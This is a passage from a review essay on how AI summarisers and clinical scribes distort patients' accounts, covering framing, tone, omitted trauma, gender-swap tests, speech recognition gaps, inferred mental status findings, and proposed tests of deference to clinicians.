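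Several of the larger models framed the news more often than the human writers did. Human writers framed the news least often in health and science, in 31% of summaries, and many of the larger models exceeded that rate. Smaller models often framed the news less than the human writers, though partly because their summaries were too poor to convey any interpretation. Models given extra training on these BBC summaries framed the news less often than their counterparts without it, by roughly 8 to 19 percentage points. Training on plainly written examples may therefore reduce framing more than a prompt can, although other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

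The correction assumes that the three voting models were equally accurate on every system's writing, which is doubtful when the systems range from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The benchmark also compares a model's summary with a human one, not with the article, so a faithful summary of a slanted article would count as framed. This is a larger problem if the idea is applied to patients, because a patient's account always has the patient's own slant. "I'm not depressed, I'm worn out from looking after Mum" is an interpretation, and a summary with no framing would lose it. A yes-or-no label for framing does not show whose interpretation a clinical note contains, which is the useful thing to know.

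### Anger, fear and the pull towards neutral

More recently, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) studied products that people use every day. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, they collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They measured changes in each direction separately, which the framing-change fraction does not do.

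| Quality | Articles with it that got a milder summary | Articles without it whose summary added it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Anger faded most, but the amount varied widely by product. Edge toned it down in 73% of angry articles and Comet in 42%. Changes in fear were less predictable. Chrome reduced fear in 20% of fearful articles and added it to 15% of the others.

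Xia and colleagues present the milder tone as mostly good for news readers, and it may well be. But a patient's anger can be part of what a psychiatrist's colleagues need to know. A patient who is furious about being detained has told the psychiatrist something about the detention and about how likely they are to accept help from the same team. A note that they "expressed dissatisfaction with previous care" would be accurate but much less informative. The study does not show that AI scribes soften anger in this way, since a summariser using a psychiatric template has different instructions from one in a browser.

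One possible cause is preference training, in which people (or a model imitating their choices) compare outputs, and the summariser learns to produce the kind they prefer. In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B this way on Reddit posts and news articles, then measured how widely the summaries varied in sentiment. They report that preference training cut the variation by 30–40%, and that a second training method had a similar, somewhat weaker effect. But their detailed results range from a 12% reduction to 65%, depending on the settings.

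Their explanation is less convincing than the effect. They mainly blame a penalty that stops the model from drifting too far from the version before preference training. But that earlier version was more emotional, so a stronger penalty should preserve emotion. They found that it preserved less, and they did not explain why. Loosening the penalty for emotional words reduced the drift by about a fifth.

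Language models do not always make writing more neutral. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models revised people's essays, they increased both positive and negative emotional language. The shift towards neutral seems to depend on the task, so findings about tone in one kind of writing may not apply to another.

### Life stories

Life stories are the texts in this research that most resemble a patient's account. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists on 154 interviews from a long-running American study of adult life. The interviewer had asked people to think of their life as a book and go through its chapters, and their answers averaged about 3,000 words. Topics included racial and sexual violence, family trauma, addiction and falling in love. Nearly two-thirds of the interviewees were women, 57% were white and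 43% were Black.

The interviews were too sensitive to send to an outside company, so the team used three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each model wrote five summaries of every interview. The team asked for five to seven sentences on how the person finds meaning in life, followed by a list of the person's core values. They then repeated this with a sentence added to the prompt that gave the interviewee's race and gender.

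Subbiah and colleagues compared the summaries with the interviews using ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure similarity in wording and meaning. They used word lists to measure how much each text discussed topics such as family, work and leisure, and how pleasant, excited or powerful its language was. They also rated each text for warmth and competence, two scales psychologists use to describe stereotypes, and counted how often each value appeared in the lists.

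Three psychology students who already worked with the interviews, one of them a doctoral student, read eight in full. The eight came from two Black women, two Black men, two white women and two white men. The students rated each interview's summaries for accuracy, warmth and how competent the person seemed, noted any stereotypes, and added comments.

The most troubling part of the study by Subbiah and colleagues is the comments on how the summaries handled trauma and loss. The summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the interviewee's brother. A summary of another mentioned a father's murder without the weight the interviewee had given it. One woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, and her summary did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that safety training may have taught the models to avoid such subjects. This is only a guess, but it is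 worth testing, because a psychiatric note that left out childhood abuse could mislead everyone who later treated the patient.

The study cannot show how common these omissions are. The students also answered questions about missing material, but they wrongly believed the summaries covered the whole interview and not just the chapters. The team discarded those answers and removed the comments that depended on the misunderstanding. The pattern was still prominent in the remaining comments.

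Other summaries changed the meaning of what they kept. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people. One summary turned this into "hatred for white people". A man recounted doing well at school and then becoming addicted, and connected the addiction to his family. The summary left out both his early success and the family connection, and stated that his whole life had revolved around addiction. In a clinical record, either change would make the person look worse and harder to understand.

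More often, the summaries made lives sound better. The models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth as values. One woman said that training for her first job had overwhelmed her so much that she did not take the job, and that both her brothers had severe health problems. Llama-3.1-8B's summary omitted both facts, described her as having excelled at work, and listed determination, gratitude and resilience among her values.

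The prompt probably encouraged this, since a question about how someone finds meaning in life invites an uplifting answer. A psychiatric template focuses on symptoms, so it might well bias summaries in the opposite direction. But AI scribes also write letters to patients and progress summaries, where they would be just as prone to tell a story of recovery, even when the patient has not recovered.

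### Differences by race and gender

The students' ratings of accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 4, differed more consistently by gender than by race.

| Model | Black | White | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.88 | 2.54 | 2.96 | 2.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.92 | 2.50 |

All three models summarised women more accurately than men. For race, one model was more accurate for white interviewees, one was more accurate for Black interviewees, and Qwen showed no difference. The paper describes Qwen as more faithful to white interviewees, but its averages for the two groups are identical. Stereotyping was more one-sided than accuracy. The students found racial stereotypes in 21%, 8% and 21% of the three models' summaries of Black interviewees, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. They found gender stereotypes in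 a quarter to a third of the summaries of men, but in no more than 12% of the summaries of women.

These percentages come from four men and four women, so one awkward interview could account for much of a gap. The students also agreed on the exact rating only 58% of the time.

The automatic measures cover all 154 interviews, but they are harder to interpret. ROUGE was similar for every group. BERTScore was highest for white men in some comparisons, and Qwen's summaries were furthest in meaning from the interviews for Black men. Compared with the interviews, the summaries made white men's stories more positive and the men themselves more competent, while all three models increased the warmth score for Black men. Subbiah and colleagues point out that this matches old stereotypes of Black people as warm but less capable. But the students judged both Llama models' summaries to be less warm for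 Black interviewees than for white interviewees, so it is unclear what the automatic score measured.

The most informative comparison is between summaries of the same interview written with and without the sentence about race and gender. When the prompt identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth among his values. Llama-3.1-8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama-3.2-3B listed perseverance less often for Black women. Because the interviews were identical, the added sentence must have caused these shifts. Many of the shifts in the study are small, however, and Subbiah and colleagues accept that some of the models may still be good enough to use.

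The label was also always accurate, so the experiment shows what happened when the prompt correctly described someone as a Black man, but not how the model would have summarised the same story if the prompt had called him a white woman. Testing that requires a swap test, in which the researcher changes one feature of a text, such as the person's gender, and has the model summarise both versions.

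### The swap test in social care

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, ran a gender-swap test on real records from a London local authority. The texts were descriptions of older people's needs, each 200 to 500 words long, that social workers wrote between 2010 and 2020. Rickman removed any that would not make sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and any that mentioned domestic violence.

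Llama 3 then rewrote each description with the gender reversed. For example, "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became a description of Mr Smith, a man of the same age with the same needs. Rickman kept a pair only if both versions had the same number of sentences and matching word counts, apart from gendered words. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women.

Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. Two of the models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, date from 2019 and served as a baseline. The other two, Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were released in 2024.

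The test applies counterfactual fairness, under which a model is fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything else unchanged. Because language models vary their wording from one run to the next, Rickman looked for differences across many summaries rather than requiring each pair to match.

Rickman first tested three sentiment classifiers for bias by running them on the original pairs, which differed only in gender. One gave the male and female versions significantly different scores, so Rickman dropped it. Its bias could have been mistaken for bias in the summarisers.

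Rickman found that Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone and contained more words about health than its summaries of women.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

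Gemma's gaps are about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure, including the frequency of individual words.

In social care, a more negative summary can be more useful to the person it describes, because councils allocate help according to need. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times and 105 times, and "disabled" 18 times and once. It used "despite" more for women (753 times against 478), often to describe them as managing in spite of their difficulties. One summary described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The corresponding summary of a woman read: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19,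 while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

The largest difference was in the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", but opened a man's by describing him directly. In a summary with a length limit, such phrases use up words that could have described a diagnosis.

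Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented illnesses for men. Searches for 54 medical terms across all four models' summaries found only 18 cases of a condition missing from the source, so the difference came mainly from leaving out women's conditions.

The older models' summaries differed less consistently between women and men, but individual summaries could still do damage. BART wrote in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the corresponding man's summary. A social worker who read the woman's summary might think differently of her. Overall, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

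The test's main strength is that only gender differed between the two inputs, so a consistent difference in the output must come from the model. The paired quotations are weaker evidence than the counts, because the same text can produce different summaries by chance and Rickman chose the pairs to illustrate the pattern. Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 artificial case notes and found the same contrast between Gemma and Llama 3.

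However, a swap test changes only the gender in a text, so it leaves out most of the ways gender affects a record. Women and men may describe the same pain differently, and a social worker may already have played down a woman's needs when writing the portrait. The same understatement would then appear in the man's version. The test also began with professionals' writing, so it cannot show what happens to people's own words. Whether a gap like Gemma's amounts to identity prejudice is a separate question.

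Llama 3's clean result also offers only limited reassurance, because Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, shifted its lists of values by gender in the life-story study. The tasks may explain the difference, since a question about someone's values leaves more room for stereotypes than a description of their mobility. A council that wants to know whether its tool treats men and women alike would have to test that tool on the kind of text it summarises. Rickman has published code for such tests.

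### Accent, personality and speech

An AI scribe works from speech, so it can also treat people differently because of how they sound. *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* (Draper, Leake and colleagues, 2026) tested one scribe on simulated general practice consultations in Bristol. *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test*, an article on the trade site HealthManagement, gives more detail on the design.

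To test the effect of personality, the team had an actor perform each of four scenarios (diarrhoea, sleep apnoea, work stress and a headache) in five styles, one for each "Big Five" trait. They compared the scribe's summaries with checked transcripts and counted omissions, inaccuracies and inventions. Summaries of extraverted patients had the most errors, with a median of 3.5, and those of conscientious patients had the fewest, with a median of 1.5. None of the differences were statistically significant, but with only four consultations in each style, the study could have detected only a very large effect. It also did not score tone, so a summary that made an anxious patient sound calm would have counted as correct if it kept all the facts.

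To test the effect of accents, the team kept the words the same and changed the voice. They used mostly synthetic speech in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents, and added some human recordings, including a Nigerian accent. Across 70 consultations, neither the patient's accent nor the doctor's significantly affected the number of errors. Most errors were omissions. In the transcripts, the scribe sometimes missed the end of a word in a way that affected negation, which could reverse what a patient meant.

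Using identical scripts isolates the effect of pronunciation, but people from different communities also differ in vocabulary, grammar and rhythm. A paper on nurses' AI scribes, also titled *Beyond Time Saved*, describes less reassuring results from a test of four speech-recognition systems on real conversations between American home-care patients and their nurses. All four performed significantly worse for Black patients than for White patients, and the gap was widest for emotional and social language. If a scribe loses those words during transcription, even a perfectly fair summariser cannot restore them.

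Speech impairments produced the clearest differences in the Bristol study. The scribe recognised nearly every word in recordings of people with a cleft palate, but did much worse with phonological impairment, in which a person has difficulty with the sound patterns of a language. Articulation disorders also caused many errors. The recordings were not medical conversations, so the team could test only the transcripts, not the summaries. The five conditions did not include the slurred speech that some psychiatric medicines cause, which would be the most relevant to a psychiatric clinic.

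Single-speaker recordings miss some problems that arise in everyday use. General practitioners interviewed for *Ambient scribe in general practice* found that summaries were worse when patients switched between languages or several people took part in the consultation. The evaluation framework *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published studies of AI scribes cover English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. Patients who rely on a relative to interpret are therefore among those researchers know least about, and the scribe may also have trouble telling the patient's words from the relative's.

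### Tests of newer models

Researchers have run many swap tests on more recent models, but mostly to examine decisions rather than summaries. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), for example, tests how models rank the urgency of emergency patients. Its main swap changes the patient's gender and first name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs and medical history the same. Other versions change only the gender or only the name, or remove both. Comparing the versions helps show whether a model reacts to the word "female" or to a name such as Keisha, which may also suggest the patient's race.

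*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit of six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, reviews similar earlier work. In emergency triage, reversing the patient's gender changed the decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on which of five commercial models the researchers used. These figures need a baseline, because a model may also give different answers when the case stays the same.

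Gemma and Llama 3 differed from each other, and *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in current models, which have stable sex biases that differ from one model to another. A hospital therefore cannot infer much about its own AI scribe from a test of a competing product.

Tests that compare only a model's decisions can also miss bias in the wording of a note. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model may give the same answer for two patients but add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle, pain tolerance or willingness to take medication. These assumptions could affect how a clinician understands the case. No published study appears to have repeated Rickman's swap test on summaries by the leading models of 2026.

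For psychiatry, gender may not be the most important feature to swap. One of the triage studies reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found that models changed a patient's priority in harmful ways when the case mentioned a psychiatric history, homelessness or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. Elyn Saks's doctor made a similar mistake about her headache. An equivalent test would give a summariser the same account of a headache with and without a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and compare how much of the account remained in each note.

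## What notes assert that the patient never said

Some statements in draft notes have no source in the conversation. Physicians at Davis found invented content in about one draft in nine, and *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on the risks of AI scribes, mentions notes of examinations that never took place and diagnoses that did not exist. These are clear errors, but a psychiatric note has to go beyond the patient's words because it also records what the clinician noticed and concluded. Software that drafts those parts must infer them, and readers can't tell from the note alone whether an inference is sound.

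### Three operations in one draft

Roth and Ayers argue that an AI scribe does three different jobs when it drafts a psychiatric note. It organises what the patient said into a history, infers observations for the mental status examination, and generates diagnostic reasoning for the assessment and plan. They define each job by comparing the claims in that part of the note with the evidence the software had. The distinction doesn't depend on how the software works internally.

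| Part of the note | Evidence the software has | Typical failure | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | The transcript of what the patient said | Omission, distortion, lost nuance | The draft against the recording, and the choice of words |
| Mental status examination | Enough for some headings, none for others | An inference that reads as a direct observation | The draft against what the clinician saw |
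| Assessment and plan | The transcript, with little of the patient's longer history | The clinician settles too early on the draft's conclusion | Whether the draft's framing has coloured the clinician's own view |

Their article is a Personal View, *The Lancet Psychiatry*'s label for an argued opinion, and they have not tested the scheme. They also assume a perfect transcript, but the transcripts of the Berlin interviews were imperfect.

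Roth and Ayers consider the evidence for the history basically sound, since the patient did say most of it. However, a small study found definite answers on topics that, according to the transcript, nobody had raised. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared six intake interviews by clinicians with ten by a language model. The clinicians gave such answers five times in six sessions and the model 21 times in ten, or 2.5 times as often per session. The guesses may have depended on how common a problem is. For example, neither ever assumed the answer was no for family psychiatric history, which is fairly common.

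The model in that study conducted the interview, so the result may not apply to a scribe that only listens. But this kind of error matters in any patient history, because "No previous self-harm" reads as the patient's answer to a question, and a reader has no reason to suspect that nobody asked it.

The clinician's memory is an imperfect check on such entries. In the same study, forms that clinicians filled in from memory matched forms extracted from the transcript on 87.1% of yes-or-no items.

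### Observations that the recording does not contain

A doctor examining a patient's chest may say "lungs clear bilaterally" aloud, and the AI scribe can transcribe it. Psychiatrists seldom narrate a mental status examination, because telling patients they look unkempt or are avoiding eye contact could easily damage the rapport the interview depends on. The scribe therefore has to fill in findings that nobody said aloud.

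How well it can do this depends on the heading. A transcript shows whether someone's thoughts keep wandering off the point. A flat or trembling voice is audible, but most products work only from the words. Neither the transcript nor the audio captures eye contact, restlessness or the smell of alcohol.

In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a language model rated the symptoms of people at risk of schizophrenia from interview transcripts. When the interviews were semi-structured, its ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as clinicians agree with one another. It usually did worse with free-form interviews. The paper suggests that transcripts mostly contain information about what the interviewer asked, and less about movements and mannerisms. A scribe may therefore be quite good at some parts of the mental status examination and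 have no information for others.

Models may also record findings they never elicited. In the simulated hospital built by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 covered 56% of the expected mental status content in its interviews but 66% in its notes, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro covered 23% and 44%. But the models could also have picked up a simulated patient's manner without asking about it, or the two stages may have been scored differently, so this needs a direct test.

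Cameras and better audio would supply some of the missing evidence, but Roth and Ayers think the finding would still be a problem because it would be a machine's inference in a section whose format has always meant that a clinician looked. Readers might even question it less as it became more plausible. Roth and Ayers propose provenance labels that mark a statement as said, observed or inferred.

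Roth and Ayers acknowledge that psychiatrists' mental status examinations are not very reliable. Still, a psychiatrist who writes "good eye contact" was in the room, and a colleague can ask them what they saw. Roth and Ayers advise clinicians to write down appearance, eye contact, movement and smell soon after the appointment, ideally before reading the draft. They ask developers not to fill in fields that the available input cannot support.

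### Diagnoses that the clinician did not state

Many products draft the assessment and plan from what the clinician tells the patient at the end of the appointment. If the clinician explains the diagnosis and the reasons for it, the software mainly has to write them down, but if the clinician says only "let's try something else and meet in a month", the software has to supply the reasoning. Roth and Ayers therefore advise clinicians to state their assessment aloud when appropriate, which also lets the patient object before anything is in the note.

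In one example, a patient describes mood swings. The AI's draft note favours bipolar disorder, which is reasonable given only one conversation. A psychiatrist who has known the patient for years might instead see a long-standing difficulty regulating emotion, or the effects of drugs or alcohol.

The draft may not show how little evidence supports it. Roth and Ayers cite an experiment in which researchers gave medical language models a cancer case without the information needed to determine its stage. Under direct prompting, one leading model named a definite stage in every trial, while another pointed out the uncertainty. A clinic would need to know which of these models its own product resembles.

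A scribe's diagnosis appears where the clinician's own would normally go, so it is less visibly a suggestion than a pop-up alert. A clinician who reads it before forming an opinion starts from that diagnosis and adjusts from there, which psychologists call anchoring. Roth and Ayers infer this from research on other kinds of automation, and they accept that a draft could also raise a possibility the clinician had missed. They advise clinicians to note their own impression before reading the draft.

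A different output format would make the reasoning easier to check. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system in which one component interviews the person and another, working only from the transcript, ranks possible diagnoses and lists the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence for each. In the running example, "I'm not depressed" would belong in the list of evidence against depression. An ordinary draft has no such list, so it can leave the sentence out.

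In the New York survey on consent, more patients were comfortable with AI for routine notes (63%) than with AI support for treatment planning (43%) or diagnosis (30%).

### How "normal psychomotor activity" can support a wrong plan

Roth and Ayers worry most that errors in different parts of a note can reinforce each other. They imagine a patient with worsening depression and obvious physical signs of it, which a psychiatrist would have noticed and recorded. The patient might move very slowly but still answer questions coherently. From those answers, the AI scribe writes "normal psychomotor activity", meaning that the speed and amount of movement were unremarkable.

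The scribe then drafts an assessment that fits this finding and proposes continuing outpatient treatment for the depression. The examination and the plan both came from the same transcript, which contained no information about how the patient moved. Their agreement therefore does not confirm the finding, though it looks like confirmation to the clinician reading the note. Marked slowing can be a sign of severe depression, so the true finding might have led to closer monitoring or hospital admission.

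A clinician might have caught either error alone. A plan for mild illness would look odd beside a note of severe slowing, and a wrong observation would do less harm if the plan did not depend on it. But most products deliver the whole note at once, so nobody reviews the observation before it is used in the plan. Changing the software's internal design would not help either, because somebody has to compare the finding with what the clinician saw, and the software never had that information.

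The case is hypothetical, and Roth and Ayers don't report a real one. It is strong because every step is ordinary. A clinician who had jotted down "very slow today" before opening the draft would probably have stopped the sequence.

They also cite *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026), which found that notes made with AI scribes documented more psychiatric symptoms, but that these visits were less likely to lead to psychiatric intervention. This association is a reason not to assume that a fuller note reflects closer attention, though it does not show that the scribes caused anyone to miss treatment.

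### What social workers found in their drafts

The best-known real examples of invented content come from the Ada Lovelace Institute's study of social care in England and Scotland. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 local authorities between spring and autumn 2025 and grouped their answers by theme, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with people's legal rights to care. Tight budgets were driving adoption of AI tools, and councils measured time saved far more than effects on the people receiving care. Nearly all the social workers benefited, though unevenly. They differed widely in how carefully they checked drafts, and nobody had settled where the tools were safe to use.

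The most serious error concerned suicide. One social worker's draft "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", although the client had "at no point" talked about it, as Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports. The worker noticed and removed it. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes false warnings of this kind as having appeared in "official records", but Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, was clear that this one never reached the council's system. He was speaking at a webinar on children's social care, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

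Other errors got through. An interviewee had seen wrong names in a child's file, and a passage about somebody's cat. In one draft, a child's account had turned into nonsense about "fishfingers or flies or trees". Another social worker had a tool redraft a document and found that it had added words nobody had said. Errors added in redrafting are especially easy to miss, because a worker who has checked the first version may not think to check the second.

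Some of these errors are more dangerous than others. Anyone who reads the line about fishfingers will know that something went wrong, although the child's actual words may be lost. An invented mention of suicidal ideation is plausible in a social care record, so a hurried reader would have no reason to query it.

Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE offers one explanation for plausible inventions in Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*: when the sound is poor or there is a long silence, the language model fills the gap with likely text. She calls this a design choice that makes both usable output and fabrication more likely. It would be a bad choice for conversations about distress, because people often fall silent during them. But nobody has traced the cause of the false entry about suicide, and the tool could equally have introduced it when summarising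 an accurate transcript.

The template also affects what the notes include. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the webinar that a "general meeting" template in his council's tool keeps talk of the weather and football, while a formal supervision template removes it. He describes the tool as a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in. That comparison fits the transcript, but the tool also separates informal talk from the rest of the conversation, which a typist does not do.

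Checking ranged from a two-minute skim before pasting the text into the council's system to a line-by-line review that used up all the time saved. CASCAIDr reports that some interviewees saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main danger was forgetting to press record. Some councils banned the tools for statutory assessments, and others allowed them if a worker reviewed the output. Bruff said that no interviewee thought errors were slipping into their own records, but several had seen them in colleagues' work.

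The public seems to care a lot about this step. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about an imaginary needs assessment. They rated it much worse on almost every measure of fairness if the description did not include a social worker checking the AI summary. With a check, they mostly accepted the tool. The description did not include how long the check took.

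This evidence doesn't show how often AI scribes invent things. One person recalled one false entry about suicide, and the total number of drafts the interviewees had read is unknown. People remember alarming errors better than dull ones, which would make inventions seem more common than they are. But interviewees couldn't mention errors that nobody had noticed, which would make inventions seem less common. Councils' own evaluations rarely help because they focus on efficiency. Parker calls the sample small-scale and adds that no independent evaluation compares the tools' accuracy. Parker also says the drafts may turn out to be as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

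The interviews show that such errors occur in real work and that some reach the file. They ended a year before the Department of Health and Social Care published its guidance in November 2026, so the tools and the checking may have improved since.

### "Low mood" and "limited insight"

A recording could have disproved the false entry about suicide. Two phrases in the running example would be harder to refute.

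The patient said, "I'm not depressed, I'm worn out from looking after Mum," and the draft reads "Low mood". A reader will assume that the patient complained of low mood, when the patient's only remark on the subject was to deny being depressed. The draft doesn't strictly contradict the patient, because depression is a diagnosis and low mood is a symptom.

Any of Roth and Ayers's three operations could have produced the phrase. It is wrong as history. As part of the mental status examination, it uses the wrong words, since psychiatrists conventionally record mood as the patient describes it and put their own impression under "affect". As a diagnostic opinion, it might be right, because exhaustion and the thought that everyone would sleep better without you are both common in depression, and people can be depressed without recognising it. The draft does not show which of these it is, so the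 psychiatrist cannot tell whether to check it against the recording, their own observations or their reasoning.

"Limited insight" depends on "low mood", because a patient can lack insight into an illness only if they have it. The only possible grounds for it are that the patient rejected the label "depressed" and stopped the medication, for a reason the draft leaves out. Little else in the patient's fifty words suggests poor awareness. They noticed an effect of the tablets, reported it to a doctor, gave a reason for their exhaustion and volunteered a frightening thought.

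The note records the patient's disagreement as a symptom. As with "normal psychomotor activity", two entries seem to support each other. One says the patient has low mood, and the other says they have limited insight, which would explain why they deny it. Both may come from the one sentence where the patient said they were not depressed.

### Why the patient can hardly contest it

Patients do correct their notes. Healthwatch England, which represents NHS users, found that AI scribes get drug names and diagnoses wrong and that patients often spot the mistakes (reported in Guillaud, 2026, *La transcription automatique en ses limites*). A patient who points out the wrong drug can expect a clinician to check the prescription.

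A claim about medication can be checked against the prescription, but no similar record exists for "limited insight." Playing the recording would only confirm that the patient disagreed, which is the basis for the judgement. If the patient writes to the clinic to insist that they are exhausted and not depressed, the letter looks like more evidence of limited insight. The patient could clearly show insight only by accepting the diagnosis they wanted to dispute.

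The phrase also leaves out what the patient supposedly fails to see, so a reader may apply it to everything the patient says, including that the tablets made life feel like television. Ronald Pies's rule is that credibility should be judged claim by claim, but a reader can't do that when the note doesn't specify which claim is in doubt.

When a psychiatrist writes "limited insight", the patient can at least ask why. If an AI scribe drafted the phrase and the psychiatrist signed it without much thought, there may never have been a reason, and the psychiatrist could end up coming up with one afterwards to defend having signed it. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI scribes add judgements about insight, but a mental status template with a heading for insight prompts the scribe for one every time it is used.

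### When a judgement about insight is legitimate

Some people are badly mistaken about their own illness, and the clinicians treating them need to know. A man who has slept two hours a night for a week and spent his savings might say he has never felt better, while his sister describes two earlier episodes that began the same way and ended in hospital. A note recording that he does not recognise he is becoming ill would warn the next clinician that he is unlikely to ask for help or keep taking his medication. His behaviour and his sister's account are evidence of illness whether or not he agrees with the diagnosis.

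That independence is the most important test, and Sakakibara likewise requires grounds beyond the diagnosis. The psychiatrist should also have asked how the patient explains what is happening and considered whether the explanation could be right, since caring for a parent does wear people out. Crichton and colleagues described a former nun whose beliefs looked like illness until a tribunal considered her faith.

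A judgement about insight also needs to specify what the insight is about. Psychiatrists usually ask whether people recognise that they are ill, whether they see unusual experiences as part of the illness, and whether they accept that they need treatment. The answers can differ. A woman may know that her voices are a symptom and still refuse a drug that made her gain twenty kilos. "Limited insight" would describe her badly and omit her reason for refusing, which her next doctor could do something about. The patient in the running example knows that something is wrong and disputes only what it is.

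Software working from a transcript can rarely meet these conditions. It cannot question the patient, and it usually has little of the medical record and nothing from the family. Roth and Ayers do not discuss insight, but their advice to leave unsupported fields blank suits it well. The psychiatrist in the example could then write "says they are worn out from caring, not depressed; I suspect depression because of the thoughts at night". This records that the two disagree and gives the psychiatrist's reason, which the patient can answer.

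## Whether and why summaries take the professional's perspective

The summariser in the running example had no professional opinion to side with. The fifty words it summarised were all the patient's, and no psychiatrist in the passage had called the patient depressed. Yet its draft used "low mood" and "limited insight", which sound like a psychiatrist's opinion of the patient. "Taking the professional's perspective" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

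### Three claims about deference

A summary could give the professional's statements more space than the patient's, or settle disagreements in the professional's favour. It could also describe the patient from the professional's viewpoint, even if the patient gets plenty of space and the two never disagreed.

Comparing the share of each speaker's statements that a summary keeps is fairer than counting the lines each speaker gets, because patients usually have more to tell. If a patient makes 40 statements in an appointment and the clinician makes 10, a note that keeps 12 of the patient's and 8 of the clinician's still consists mostly of the patient's statements, but it has kept only 30% of what the patient said and 80% of what the clinician said.

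The evidence is mixed on whether summaries give more space to what doctors say than to what patients say. In the Mayo Clinic and Plymouth study of cardiology consultations, the best small model dropped most of what patients had said about their lives, but it may have dropped as large a share of what doctors said. Fox and colleagues found that three commercial scribes failed most often on allergies and medication, which would be surprising if they simply favoured doctors, who care a great deal about both.

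In Bortolotti's recordings, human practitioners settle disagreements too early. Robert's practitioner, for example, kept "not tonight" and set aside his statement that he was suicidal. To find out whether a summariser does the same, researchers need to check which version ends up in the note when two people in a conversation contradict each other, which an overall error rate does not measure.

The evidence is strongest that summaries adopt the professional's viewpoint. Calling a patient "non-compliant" makes sense only if you think the patient should have followed the prescription. The scribe in Dubai wrote "denied auditory hallucinations", and the drafts at Irvine favoured "believes" over "states". In both places, the drafts described patients the way clinicians do before any clinician had edited the text. Some of that language may have come from what the doctors said aloud, though doctors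 seldom tell patients what they "deny" or "believe".

### A role-exchange test

The claim about disagreements is the easiest to test cleanly. In a role-exchange test, a kind of swap test, researchers write a short consultation in which the doctor and the patient contradict each other about a fact, then write a second version with the two claims swapped. In one version, the patient says they rang the clinic in March about the tablets, and the doctor says there was no call. In the other, the doctor says the patient rang, and the patient says they did not.

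A summariser drafts a note from each version, and a rater records whose claim the note presents as fact. The results for 100 such pairs might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Who says there was a call | Doctor's version as fact | Patient's version as fact | Both versions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 50 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Doctor | 70 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

> lean towards the professional = average share of notes giving the professional's version − average share giving the patient's version

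Here the doctor's version averages 60% and the patient's 10%, a lean of 50 percentage points toward the doctor. Both rows are needed to show this, because the first could also be explained by a summariser that tends to write that nothing happened whenever people disagree. Such a summariser would have favoured the patient in the second row, where the patient denies the call. The doctor is ahead in both rows, so the role matters. The content matters a little too, since the doctor does better when claiming that the call took place.

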